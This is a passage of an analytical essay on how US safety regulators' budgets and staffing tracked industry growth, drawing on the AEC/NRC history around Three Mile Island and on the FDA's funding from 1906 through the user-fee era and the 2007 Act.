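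Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its licensing and inspection caseload by about 600 percent, according to Walker and Wellock. With caseload as the activity measure, the safety ratio in 1970, relative to 1965, was

1.5 / 7 = 0.21

The AEC's regulatory staff grew by 50% from 1965 to 1970 while its caseload grew by 600%, an elasticity of 0.08. The average regulator therefore had between four and five times as many cases in 1970 as in 1965. The FAA's staff had an even lower elasticity in the 1960s, but its traffic per employee only about doubled.

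The staffing shortfall led partly to longer reviews. The average construction permit review took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, so reviewers didn't simply give each application a fifth of the attention. Utilities complained about the wait, and one executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Each application also took more work, because engineers had scaled up designs from much smaller plants and utilities wanted to build nearer to cities. Caseload counts alone therefore probably understate how far staffing fell behind.

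The AEC was short of qualified professionals, so a bigger budget might not have solved the problem quickly. A surge in applications also didn't automatically bring in money for more staff. Even a decade later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, expected only about $13 million from licence and indemnification fees, against a budget of $468 million (*Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 1981*, 1980). It had to pass the fees on to the Treasury.

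### What happens when a reactor loses its coolant

The larger reactors made one kind of accident much more worrying. In an ordinary American power reactor, water flows through the core, where the fuel is, and carries away the heat. A severe loss-of-coolant accident would go roughly as follows:

1. A large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes.
2. The reactor shuts down, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and give off heat, which engineers call decay heat.
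3. The emergency core cooling system pumps new water into the reactor to remove that heat.
4. If too little of the new water reaches the core, the fuel overheats and melts.
5. The molten fuel may melt through the steel vessel around the core, leaving the containment building as the last barrier.

Experts were confident that the containment building in the early, smaller plants would hold even if the fuel melted. But a larger core produces more decay heat, and manufacturers hadn't enlarged containment buildings in proportion. The fuel might melt through the concrete floor into the ground, or react with water and cause a steam explosion.

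The AEC set up a task force on the problem in 1966 at the urging of its outside experts. William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory led the group, which reported in October 1967. It thought a meltdown was improbable and the cooling designs were reliable, but it accepted that containment could fail if emergency cooling failed. Safety in the new plants therefore depended on emergency cooling systems that engineers had hardly tested. Utilities had bought 55 reactors in the three years to the end of 1967.

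### The diverted money and the Idaho tests

The AEC had been planning the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) since the early 1960s. It was to be a small reactor in Idaho in which researchers could study a loss of coolant. Weak management, a design change and reduced funding repeatedly delayed it.

The AEC took money from LOFT and from other safety research on the types of reactor that utilities were buying, and put it into the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, considered the breeder "a priority national goal" that could provide almost unlimited energy. The regulatory staff and the outside experts both complained about the transfer. This was worse than an ordinary lag, because safety research on existing reactor types was losing money while the number of those reactors was rising.

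In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary "semiscale" experiments to help design LOFT. They used a model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and heated it electrically. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. High steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

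Nobody had predicted the experiment's result, which gave a strong reason to doubt the methods the AEC used to calculate whether emergency cooling was adequate. It didn't prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant, because the model differed from a real reactor in size, design and the channels that carried the water.

Seaborg then telephoned the White House budget office to plead, for the first time, for more money for safety research on existing reactor types. This is good evidence for an anticipatory increase, since he was reacting to a test result, not an accident. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress. At the time, utilities were pressing for faster licensing, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder.

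In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. The lost electricity was a compliance cost, although no safety budget would have included it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless. Some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The AEC began public hearings in early 1972, hoping to settle the matter for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made only small but important revisions.

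A dispute about radiation also led to stricter rules without an accident. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that exposing the whole population to the permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year. Most radiation specialists thought this far too high. In June 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed design objectives that cut permitted releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. The cost was probably much smaller than that factor suggests, because in 1968 most plants were already releasing less than 1 percent of the permitted amount in gases and less than 3 percent in liquids.

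### How much of the research money came before Three Mile Island?

By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's double role of promoting and regulating nuclear power had become hard to defend. Congress split the agency in two and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in January 1975. The NRC also took over the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a program of reactor safety experiments.

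The NRC's research contracts came to $52 million in fiscal year 1975 and $209 million in 1981, with about $108 million planned for 1986, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. The Three Mile Island accident happened between the first two dates, so these totals alone don't show how much of the increase came after it. The NRC's annual budget requests break the period down further.

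| Fiscal year | Research office | Inspection and enforcement | Whole agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 (actual) | $157.4m | $34.4m | $325.8m |
| 1980 (estimate) | $204.1m | $45.0m | $423.0m |
| 1981 (estimate) | $228.2m | $53.9m | $468.5m |
| 1982 (actual) | $220.3m | $59.5m | $466.5m |
| 1983 (estimate) | $209.5m | $69.3m | $475.3m |
| 1984 (actual) | $190.7m | $82.5m | $475.3m |
| 1985 (actual) | $150.0m | $94.6m | $445.4m |
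| 1986 (estimate) | $134.7m | $98.2m | $431.3m |
| 1987 (estimate) | $113.5m | $98.5m | $405.0m |

The first three rows come from the request for 1981. The next two are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983), the row for 1984 is from its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 1986/87* (1985), and the rest are from its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 1987* (1986). All sums are in nominal dollars. The 1986 estimates leave out a 4.3 percent cut that Congress had required across the agency.

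The research office's totals are somewhat larger than the contract figures from the National Academies, so the two series need adjusting before comparison. In 1981 the contracts equalled about 92 percent of the office's estimated total. Applying the same proportion to 1979 gives contracts of about $144 million. On that basis, the share of the 1975–1981 increase that had arrived by fiscal year 1979 was

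(144 − 52) / (209 − 52) = 0.59

Adjusting for the high inflation of these years raises the share to about 70 percent. The adjustment is based on another research budget, which the National Academies give in both current and 1985 dollars. Both the adjusted and unadjusted shares are approximate, but only a very large error would reverse the conclusion.

The accident on 28 March 1979 came near the middle of fiscal year 1979, which ran from October 1978 to September 1979. The NRC shifted money to deal with it in the following months, and some of that may be in the 1979 research figure. But large increases were already under way. In 1976 Congress passed a bill authorising $20.9 million more for NRC research than President Ford had requested, and a memorandum in the Ford Library calls the higher total "undesirable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Budget Markup* (1978) records the commissioners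 settling their 1980 request in August 1978. In one session, according to an NRC transcript, the total stood at about $395 million, which was $65 million above the president's budget for 1979. LOFT accounted for $17 million of the difference.

The Three Mile Island accident roughly doubled the growth in the NRC's planned budget for 1980. In *Public Law 95-209* (1977), Congress authorised $297.7 million for the whole agency for 1978, and it appropriated $326.6 million for 1979, about 10 percent more. The NRC's plan for 1980 came to $417.4 million, a rise of 28 percent. This included a supplement of $49.2 million for work arising from the accident, without which the rise would have been 13 percent.

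Actual payments rose more smoothly, because the NRC pays for research contracts over several years. OpenTheBooks, a group that campaigns for open government accounts, lists NRC outlays of $231 million in 1977, $309 million in 1979 and $417 million in 1981. They grew 34 percent in the first two years and 35 percent in the next two, so the effect of the 1979 accident might be hard to see from payments alone.

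The increase before 1979 seems to have been mostly anticipatory. One competing explanation is the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. A technician using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cable insulation, and the fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. It led to new fire rules and may have made Congress more generous. But the fire doesn't explain why the research money went largely to emergency cooling. Idaho, where LOFT was, received about 40 percent of the NRC's research contracts in 1975, and its contracts quadrupled by 1981, in step with the whole programme.

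Part of the increase was also spending on LOFT that the AEC, which had planned the project since the early 1960s, could have done during the boom. By the late 1970s, when the NRC spent the money, most of the reactors the research was meant to inform were already built or under construction, and the NRC received no applications for new construction permits after 1978.

### What the utilities spent on research

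Utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972 to do research for the whole industry. Members pay according to how much power they produce, so EPRI's income should grow with electricity generation even without an accident. Its nuclear budget grew much faster than generation, from $28.4 million in 1975 to $76.9 million in 1978 (in 1985 dollars), probably because the institute was still being set up.

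In constant dollars, the 1978 budget was the highest that the National Academies record up to 1985. The budget fell to $71.2 million in 1979, stayed almost the same in 1980 and fell again in 1981. It came close to the 1978 peak only in 1983, at $76.4 million. The series therefore shows little effect from Three Mile Island. Only about a third of the institute's nuclear spending in 1985, some $22 million, was for safety. Most of the rest went on making plants cheaper and more reliable to run, which can also improve safety.

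Utilities also responded to the accident by setting up their own inspection body and paying for a joint project on severe accidents to prepare for new NRC rules. Groups of plant owners spent about $16 million in 1985 on shared problems such as steam generators, earthquakes and hydrogen control. The National Academies' committee believed that reactor manufacturers spent tens of millions of dollars a year on safety research, but the companies kept their figures confidential. A complete account of private research might therefore show a response to the accident that doesn't appear in EPRI's budget.

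### A small leak in a system built for large ones

Safety research in the 1970s concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the coolant instead escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open. The control room instruments didn't show clearly what was happening, and the operators didn't recognise that the reactor was losing coolant. Emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

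The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that could be traced to the accident. But the largest item in the safety research budget had addressed a different sequence of events. In this case, how the NRC divided its money mattered at least as much as the total. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, as Walker and Wellock note, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. Doing so would have cost very little compared with a test reactor.

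After the accident the NRC moved its research towards small leaks, human error, damaged fuel and how containment buildings behave during a meltdown. It also expanded its work on estimating the probability of accidents. Funding for that work doubled between 1981 and 1986, while the research programme as a whole shrank by about half.

Much of that decline came from the end of LOFT, the Idaho laboratory's test reactor. The laboratory's NRC research contracts fell from about $82 million in 1981 (39 percent of $209 million) to less than $20 million in 1986 (less than 18 percent of $108 million), which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the whole reduction. Spending ought to fall when researchers have finished with an expensive test reactor. But the NRC also cancelled its research on advanced reactors and cut back on waste, earth sciences and the health effects of radiation, which the end of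 LOFT doesn't explain. The industry was still growing at the time, and in January 1985 the country had 90 reactors with operating licences and 37 under construction.

Spending on inspection moved in the opposite direction, rising from $34.4 million in 1979 to $94.6 million in 1985, almost three times as much in nominal dollars. Some of the later growth may be bookkeeping, because the NRC was moving licensing work to its regional offices during these years. Still, the increase fits the lessons of Three Mile Island, where operators and equipment had failed at a plant that was already running. It suggests that the response to the accident lasted, although the research budget alone would suggest that it faded within a few years.

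Staff numbers rose more modestly, from about 2,790 at the time of the accident to a limit of 3,267 set by the Office of Management and Budget for 1982, an increase of about 17 percent. The earlier figure is inferred from the request under discussion in 1978, which would have given the agency 3,028 people, 240 more than in fiscal year 1979. The Office also kept research funding roughly level after inflation and openly questioned how much research contributed to nuclear safety. The NRC had planned to have at least two resident inspectors at every operating site, but the minimum in the budget request for 1984 was one.

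### Retrofits after the accident

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island. It resumed licences for fuel loading and low-power tests in February 1980 and issued the first full-power licence that August. Over the next nine years, it licensed more than 40 other reactors at full power. Most had received their construction permits in the mid-1970s, so their owners had to meet new requirements in plants designed under the old ones.

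Some of the changes were to equipment, such as control rooms and instruments, and others were to working practices. Operators had to complete more training and pass stricter examinations, and utilities used simulators more. Like the rules on pilots' experience and rest, these changes to working practices probably add to the wage bill every year.

Emergency planning caused some of the longest disputes. A new rule required each utility to plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant, which it needed help from state and local authorities to do. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, arguing that the island could not be evacuated. The owner had finished the plant and held a low-power licence, but eventually agreed not to operate it in return for concessions from the state.

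At Seabrook, in New Hampshire, the ten-mile zone crossed into Massachusetts, whose governor, Michael Dukakis, refused to cooperate. He refused largely because of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, although the Soviet reactor that exploded had an entirely different design. His refusal added to the delay in licensing the finished plant. In 1988 the NRC changed its rule so that it could assess a plan drawn up by the utility alone, and Seabrook received its licence in 1990.

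The NRC also tried to limit what it required of the industry. In its budget request for 1984, it described a new mechanism to control "backfits", the industry's word for retrofits, and a policy of ranking safety issues by importance. It also promised enforcement strict enough to make breaking the rules more expensive than following them.

### How much of the rising cost of reactors was for safety?

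Nuclear plants became far more expensive to build over these decades. Walker and Wellock compare Seabrook with Yankee Rowe, an early plant in Massachusetts. Oyster Creek also belongs in the comparison because of how its price was set.

| Plant | Dates | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee Rowe | Permit application 1956, operating licence 1960 | 175 MW | About $39 million | $223 |
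| Oyster Creek | Ordered 1963, in operation 1969 | 515 MW | $66 million (fixed price) | $128 |
| Seabrook | Permit application 1973, operating licence 1990 | 1,150 MW | Over $6 billion | Over $5,200 |

Seabrook cost more than 23 times as much per kilowatt as Yankee Rowe. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1960 and 1990, so the increase after inflation was between fivefold and sixfold. Estimates of cost growth that start from the fixed-price contracts of the 1960s are too high, because those prices didn't cover the cost of construction. General Electric sold Oyster Creek at a loss, for example, so the increase looks much larger when measured from that plant.

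Safety rules account for some of the increase. They required backup equipment for emergency cooling and, after the Browns Ferry fire, more fire protection. Two-step licensing made such changes more expensive because regulators could add a requirement after the concrete was in place. The utility then had to pay for redesign and rebuilding, and for interest on its loans during the delay.

But much of the growth had other causes. Manufacturers were building plants several times larger than any they had experience with, and both the coal and the nuclear plants ran into trouble. One utility executive had hoped his huge new coal stations would run like the old ones, but found that they "sure as hell don't". Coal plants didn't need emergency core cooling or an AEC licence, so nuclear safety rules can't explain their problems.

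Other requirements had little to do with reactor accidents. Nuclear plants discharge warm water that can harm fish, and by 1971 most plants planned or under construction on inland waters included cooling towers or ponds. That July, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to take its environmental duties much more seriously, and utilities expected long delays as a result. An economist might reasonably count all of this as the cost of regulation, but only part of it as safety spending.

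Seabrook's costs don't separate the effects of Three Mile Island from those of earlier changes. The plant received its construction permit in 1977, two years before the accident, and its operating licence eleven years after the accident. Its owners had to deal with the emergency cooling rules of the early 1970s, the fire and security rules that followed, the changes after 1979, and years of lawsuits and demonstrations. The comparison shows how much costs rose, but not what percentage was due to safety. The accident didn't end the boom either, because utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978.

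### From Fukushima to the present regulator

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring American plants to add new equipment and reassess their flood and earthquake risks, according to the agency's own history. American utilities also began a programme called FLEX, which gives plants additional supplies of power and water to keep safety functions working. As with Seabrook after Chernobyl, a foreign accident led to spending in the United States, but this time the money went into retrofits at plants that had not had an accident themselves.

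Attacks and near misses have had similar effects. After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC required more guards, patrols and physical barriers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the lid of the reactor vessel. An NRC task force then recommended better training in inspecting for corrosion and closer attention to how seriously plant owners took safety.

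Between such events, the agency's budget has risen and fallen with its workload. Under President Obama, the NRC once requested $1 billion, nearly 3 percent less than the year before, because it had fewer new reactors to review, according to World Nuclear News' *US budget request reflects nuclear commitments*. By fiscal year 2020, its budget was $855.6 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *NRC Requests Small Budget Plus-Up* (2020). This looks like default growth in reverse, but it isn't necessarily a cut in safety, since fewer applications need fewer reviewers.

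The government now wants more reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to make its reviews efficient, timely and predictable while continuing to protect the public, and included measures to help the agency recruit and keep staff. In 2025 the NRC adopted a new mission statement that includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Unlike the AEC, the NRC doesn't build or pay for reactors, but its stated purpose includes both deployment and protection.

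This push comes as the NRC plans for nearly a fifth fewer staff than in 2018, though faster reviews may make up some of the difference. Licence fees now cover most of the NRC's budget, so a new wave of applications could bring in money in a way that the 1960s wave didn't. Hiring may still take longer, because reviewing an unfamiliar reactor design requires experienced specialists, whom the AEC lacked when the orders arrived in 1966.

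## Did drug safety spending rise with the drug industry?

American spending on prescription drugs rose at least sevenfold after inflation between 1980 and 2006. Over the same years, the FDA's budget for human drugs tripled and its staff working on them grew by 40 percent. Earlier figures are much rougher, but they suggest that the agency's first long expansion began after an official committee reported in 1955, several years before the thalidomide disaster. Since 1992, most of the growth has come from fees on drug companies. For the first fifteen years, those fees paid mainly for reviewing new drugs for approval, and very little went to monitoring drugs already on sale.

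### The 1906 and 1938 Acts

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed public anger over filthy meat-packing plants, poisonous food preservatives and worthless patent medicines. It banned adulterated and misbranded drugs from interstate trade, so a company's drugs had to match their labels and meet published standards of strength and purity. Companies didn't have to test a drug on anyone or get permission to sell it, so compliance probably cost them little.

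The law needed inspectors to enforce it. When the government held the first civil service examination for the job, more than 2,000 people applied, about 29 passed, and it appointed 26, according to FDA's *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1978), a recorded discussion among current and former officials. Courts often fined offenders only $50.

In 1937 a company sold an untested liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This changed both how much companies had to spend and when, because they now had to pay for safety tests and an FDA application before earning anything from the drug.

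The officials are the main source for the FDA's own budget in this period. They spoke from memory and sometimes disagreed, so their figures are approximate.

| Year | FDA budget (nominal) | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | $1.25 million | 200 |
| 1955 | $4–5 million | Under 300 |
| 1971 | Not given | 600–660 |
| 1975 | $200 million | Not given |
| 1978 | $283 million | 700–750 |

Prices roughly doubled between 1936 and 1955, so the budget may have doubled in constant dollars. There are too few dates to tell whether the budget jumped after 1938 or rose gradually. The number of inspectors seems to have grown by less than half, and perhaps not at all. By 1955 the FDA was also reviewing new drugs, testing every batch of insulin and penicillin, and setting limits on pesticides in food.

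The FDA had very few people reviewing drugs. Ralph Smith, who took charge of drug review in 1950, recalled a staff of three: himself, another medical officer and a specialist in manufacturing controls. The FDA received more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years after the 1938 Act, according to its *Drugs and Foods Under the 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. The ten-thousandth took effect in June 1955. That implies roughly 500 a year after the first nine years, so each of the three staff would have had to review one every one and a half working days. Other parts of the agency presumably helped, and applications were much thinner than they later became. Even so, although the law required the FDA to review every new drug, it didn't have enough reviewers to examine each one at length.

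### The 1955 committee

The first Citizens Advisory Committee on the FDA met on 3 February 1955. Bradshaw Mintener, an assistant secretary in the department that then contained the FDA, explained to a meeting of drug manufacturers why the government had appointed it (Mintener, *The Food and Drug Administration*, 1955). He said the agency had about 800 people on enforcement, of whom about 200 were available for inspections. In 1954 they inspected about 10 percent of the 96,000 plants and warehouses that did substantial interstate business in food, drugs or cosmetics. The FDA had nearly stopped enforcing the law against economic fraud, such as selling short measure, and had cut back on sanitation work so that it could protect people from direct dangers to health.

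The 14-member committee recommended a large increase in staff and facilities over five to ten years. Wallace Janssen, an FDA official who had dealt with the committee, recalled that it wanted the agency to grow three- or fourfold and have 1,000 inspectors. At the 1954 rate, 1,000 inspectors could have visited each plant about every two years. Janssen credited the strong wording to Charles Wesley Dunn, an industry lawyer who had lobbied against important parts of the 1938 Act but believed in a strong FDA.

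An official FDA chronology credits the committee's findings with increasing the FDA's resources over the next several years, especially in its laboratories. Janssen also thought the committee had made the difference. It gave Congress a target, he said, and from then on the appropriation rose in all but a few years. This is the best evidence in the drug record for an anticipatory increase. The committee was responding to a measured shortage of inspectors, and it met before thalidomide went on sale in Europe.

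The budget's growth between 1955 and 1962 is less certain, because the recollections skip from 1955 to the 1970s. By 1978 the budget was more than fifty times the 1955 figure, or over twenty times after inflation. Much of that money paid for work the agency hadn't done in 1955, such as reviewing medical devices before sale and regulating vaccines and radiation from electronic products. The number of inspectors only about tripled and never reached 1,000. Arthur Checchi, one of the former officials, doubted the agency had ever needed so many, and thought twice the 1955 number, or somewhat less, would have been enough for its duties at the time.

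More money also didn't always mean more enforcement. John Fogarty, a congressman in charge of FDA appropriations, thought the first committee had left the job unfinished and obtained a second, which reported in about 1962. It urged the agency to rely more on educating companies. Gilbert Goldhammer, who helped run enforcement, recalled that seizures of illegal goods then fell sharply. In the early 1940s the Buffalo district alone had made 40 or 50 a month, but he remembered a later month with only 26 in the whole country. Voluntary recalls had replaced many of the seizures.

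### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had never approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies outside the United States. Drug regulation was already in dispute when the scandal broke, because Senator Estes Kefauver had begun investigating the industry in 1959. Barbara Moulton, a former FDA reviewer, told his committee that the agency was letting unsafe drugs onto the market. Smith, whose section she had criticised, later conceded there was some truth in what she said.

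The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 added costs for drug companies. Manufacturers had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, which meant more and larger trials, and they had to obtain informed consent from the patients in those trials. They also had to follow rules for controlling production, known as good manufacturing practices, and let inspectors see their records.

At the same time, Congress required the FDA to judge whether nearly 3,500 drugs introduced since 1938 were effective, but provided no money for the task, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Challenges for the FDA* (2007), a summary of a workshop on the agency's resources. The historian Philip Hilts says the same about the law as a whole, in a passage quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration*, a budget history. These accounts seem to conflict with Janssen's memory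 that appropriations rose almost every year, but both could be right if the increases that began after 1955 continued and Congress added nothing for the new duties. On that reading, thalidomide raised companies' spending on trials far more directly than it raised the FDA's budget.

Applications had also been slowing before the law changed. The total reached 13,000 by 1962, which works out to about 430 a year after mid-1955, fewer than in the preceding years. The work of reviewing them may not have shrunk, because the drugs were becoming more potent and Smith recalled that reviewers had demanded steadily more evidence throughout the 1950s, often without any change in the regulations.

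### Staff and sales, 1980 to 2006

The data are much better from 1980 onward. The Congressional Research Service compiled yearly figures from the FDA's budget requests. Total FDA staff rose 19 percent between fiscal years 1980 and 2006, from 8,182 to 9,698. Posts funded by Congress rose less than 1 percent, from 7,816 to 7,893. Posts funded from other sources, mostly user fees, increased nearly fivefold, from 366 to 1,805.

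Those totals include food, medical devices and animal drugs. The table below covers only human drugs and biologics (products made from living material, such as vaccines). It combines the two because the FDA ran them as a single programme for part of the 1980s.

| Fiscal year | Posts funded by Congress | Posts funded by fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2,609 | 0 | 2,609 |
| 1982 | 2,113 | 0 | 2,113 |
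| 1988 | 2,526 | 0 | 2,526 |
| 1992 | 3,288 | 0 | 3,288 |
| 2001 | 2,610 | 966 | 3,576 |
| 2006 | 2,531 | 1,395 | 3,926 |

FDA staff fell by 19 percent in two years at the start of the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Reagan administration's efforts to reduce regulation and federal spending may partly explain the agency's flat budgets in this period. Meanwhile, Congress kept giving the agency new duties. Frank Young, who led the FDA for part of the decade, counted 22 new activities that came without funding. One came from a 1984 law that made it easier to sell generic drugs and so increased the number of applications.

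Drug and biologics staff recovered between 1988 and 1992, growing by 30 percent, faster than in the fourteen years after fees began. Pressure from AIDS patients and a growing backlog of applications probably account for part of the increase. Congress paid for all of it from general taxation, which could therefore support rapid growth, although it didn't do so for long.

Federal estimates of national health spending put retail sales of prescription drugs at about $12 billion in 1980 and more than $200 billion in 2006. With sales as the activity measure, the FDA's human drugs programme spent about 0.6 cents for each dollar of sales in 1980 and at most 0.25 cents in 2006. In constant dollars, its budget grew by 205 percent while sales grew by about 620 percent or more:

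E = 205 / 620 = 0.33

Staff grew by 40 percent, which gives an elasticity of only about 0.06. These figures probably overstate how far the agency fell behind, because drug prices rose faster than prices in general.

Research spending is more closely tied to reviewers' workload. Michael Friedman, a former acting head of the FDA, estimated that the industry spent more than $30 billion a year on research and development in the mid-2000s. The FDA's human drugs programme cost $509 million in 2006, less than 2 cents for each dollar of that research. Public research spending also grew faster than the FDA's funding from Congress. After inflation, that funding doubled between 1980 and the mid-2000s, while the budget of the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the basic science behind new drugs, almost quadrupled.

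FDA leaders rarely asked Congress for more money. Federal budget officials forbid agencies to publicly request more than the president has proposed, so serving commissioners told Congress that they had enough. Donald Kennedy, a former commissioner, said in 2007 that officials who testify this way "have their fingers crossed underneath the witness table". The same rule hindered the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, when it tried to find out how much money the FDA needed.

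The largest single increase in appropriations from Congress, 23 percent in 2002, came after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters and was unrelated to any drug. Posts in the food programme rose from 2,445 in 2001 to 3,167 in 2003. Human drugs posts funded by Congress fell slightly in 2002 and rose by about a hundred in 2003.

### User fees and what they displaced

By the early 1990s, slow and unpredictable FDA reviews frustrated drug companies, and AIDS patients urgently wanted new treatments. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency would use the money to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. By the mid-2000s, the target was to review at least 90% of applications on time, which meant within ten months for standard applications and six for high-priority ones.

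Because companies pay when they submit applications, a busier industry can bring in money for more reviewers, which it couldn't do for the nuclear regulators of the 1960s. But fee revenue doesn't depend only on the number of applications. Each law authorises the fees for five years, sets the total revenue for the first year and adjusts it by a formula after that. Fees for the human drugs programme rose from $23 million in 1994 to $211 million in 2006. The number of applications almost certainly didn't grow ninefold, so much of the rise came from negotiations between the industry and the FDA.

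Congress wanted the fees to add to its own funding, not replace it. The law therefore included "triggers", conditions that the FDA had to meet before it could collect or spend the money. One required the agency to go on spending as much of its appropriation on drug review as it had before 1992, adjusted for inflation. This protected drug review but had a side effect elsewhere:

1. Federal pay rose every year, and Congress often didn't increase the FDA's appropriation to cover it. The agency had to find about $250 million for pay rises between 1994 and 2001.
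2. The triggers prevented it from taking that money out of drug review.
3. The FDA therefore cut staff in programmes without fees.

As a result, GAO reported in 2002, the FDA had about 1,000 more staff working on drug and biologics reviews in 2001 than in 1992, and about 1,000 fewer on other programmes, including food and medical devices. Its total staff stayed about the same. Inspections of device manufacturers fell, and the agency stopped routinely inspecting makers of lower-risk devices.

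The programme totals in the table show a smaller shift, with only 288 more posts in drugs and biologics over those nine years. The most likely reason is that reviewers took over posts from other work in the same programmes, such as checking drugs already on sale. By 2006 fees paid for 1,395 posts in drugs and biologics, but Congress was funding 757 fewer than in 1992. More than half of the fee-funded posts had in effect replaced posts that Congress used to fund, despite the triggers, which were based on money rather than staff numbers.

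Critics objected to the fees themselves, arguing that an agency that depends on an industry's money will try to please it. Some FDA staff felt uneasy for the same reason, and the industry's trade association worried about how the arrangement looked. Others replied that without fees the long delays would return. How the deadlines affected safety is a separate question from how the money changed the agency's priorities.

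### Little money for drugs already on sale

The first two fee laws, of 1992 and 1997, didn't let the FDA spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The 2002 law allowed a small amount, but only for a drug's first two or three years on the market. Jane Henney, who led the FDA from 1998 to 2001, said that the agency had asked for fee money for this monitoring since the early 1990s and that negotiators had removed it each time. She also said that Congress set aside $71 million for drug safety in 2002, then took most of it back and moved the rest elsewhere in the agency.

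Monitoring matters because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000 and the company tests it on 3,000 people. The chance of seeing even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 = 0.26

so the trial would probably show nothing. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer the injury. Trials also tend to be short, and they often leave out elderly people and those with other illnesses, who may be most at risk.

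Between 1996 and 2004, the number of review staff paid for by fees rose from 600 to 1,320, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007). The office that monitored drugs on sale grew from 52 people to 90, and fees paid for eight of them. Other offices also did some monitoring, so these figures understate it. The FDA's drug centre estimated that in 2004 it devoted 393 staff-years to the safety of drugs on sale and 700 to safety before approval. But fees gave the agency a reliable way to add review staff, and it had no similar way to add monitoring staff.

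In September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx, a widely used painkiller, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. This kind of harm was particularly hard for the FDA to detect because the agency relied heavily on reports of suspected side effects from companies, doctors and patients. Such reports can reveal a rare illness, but heart attacks are common, and a report of one can't show whether the drug was responsible. To find out, researchers have to compare large numbers of patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. The FDA had about $1 million a year for contracts to do this, which the Institute of Medicine considered too little to complete even one major study.

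The FDA asked the Institute to examine the whole system, and the Institute's committee reported in 2006. The committee recommended raising the contract budget to at least $10 million a year, and ideally to $60 million. It preferred general taxation to fees but also suggested alternatives, including a ten-cent tax on every prescription, which would raise more than $100 million a year. Revenue from this tax would rise with the number of prescriptions, which is a much better measure of how many people might be harmed than the number of applications. The committee warned that patients would end up paying the tax and that it would fall most heavily on the poor.

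### The 2007 Act

Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Until then, once a drug was approved, the FDA could in most cases only ask the company to study its safety. The Act let the FDA order such a study if there was a serious risk to investigate, require a plan for managing the risk, and fine companies that didn't comply. It also let the agency spend much more fee money on monitoring and directed it to build a system, later named Sentinel, for analysing patient records from many sources.

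GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) gives the funding of the two offices that mattered most: the Office of New Drugs, which mainly reviews applications, and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology, which mainly monitors drugs on sale. The totals include both fees and appropriations, in nominal dollars.

| Fiscal year | Surveillance office | New-drugs office | Surveillance as share of new drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
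| 2004 | $27.0m | $98.1m | 28% |
| 2005 | $24.6m | $106.1m | 23% |
| 2006 | $30.9m | $115.1m | 27% |
| 2007 | $33.8m | $123.7m | 27% |
| 2008 | $70.5m | $144.0m | 49% |
| 2009 (estimate) | $77.5m | $164.5m | 47% |

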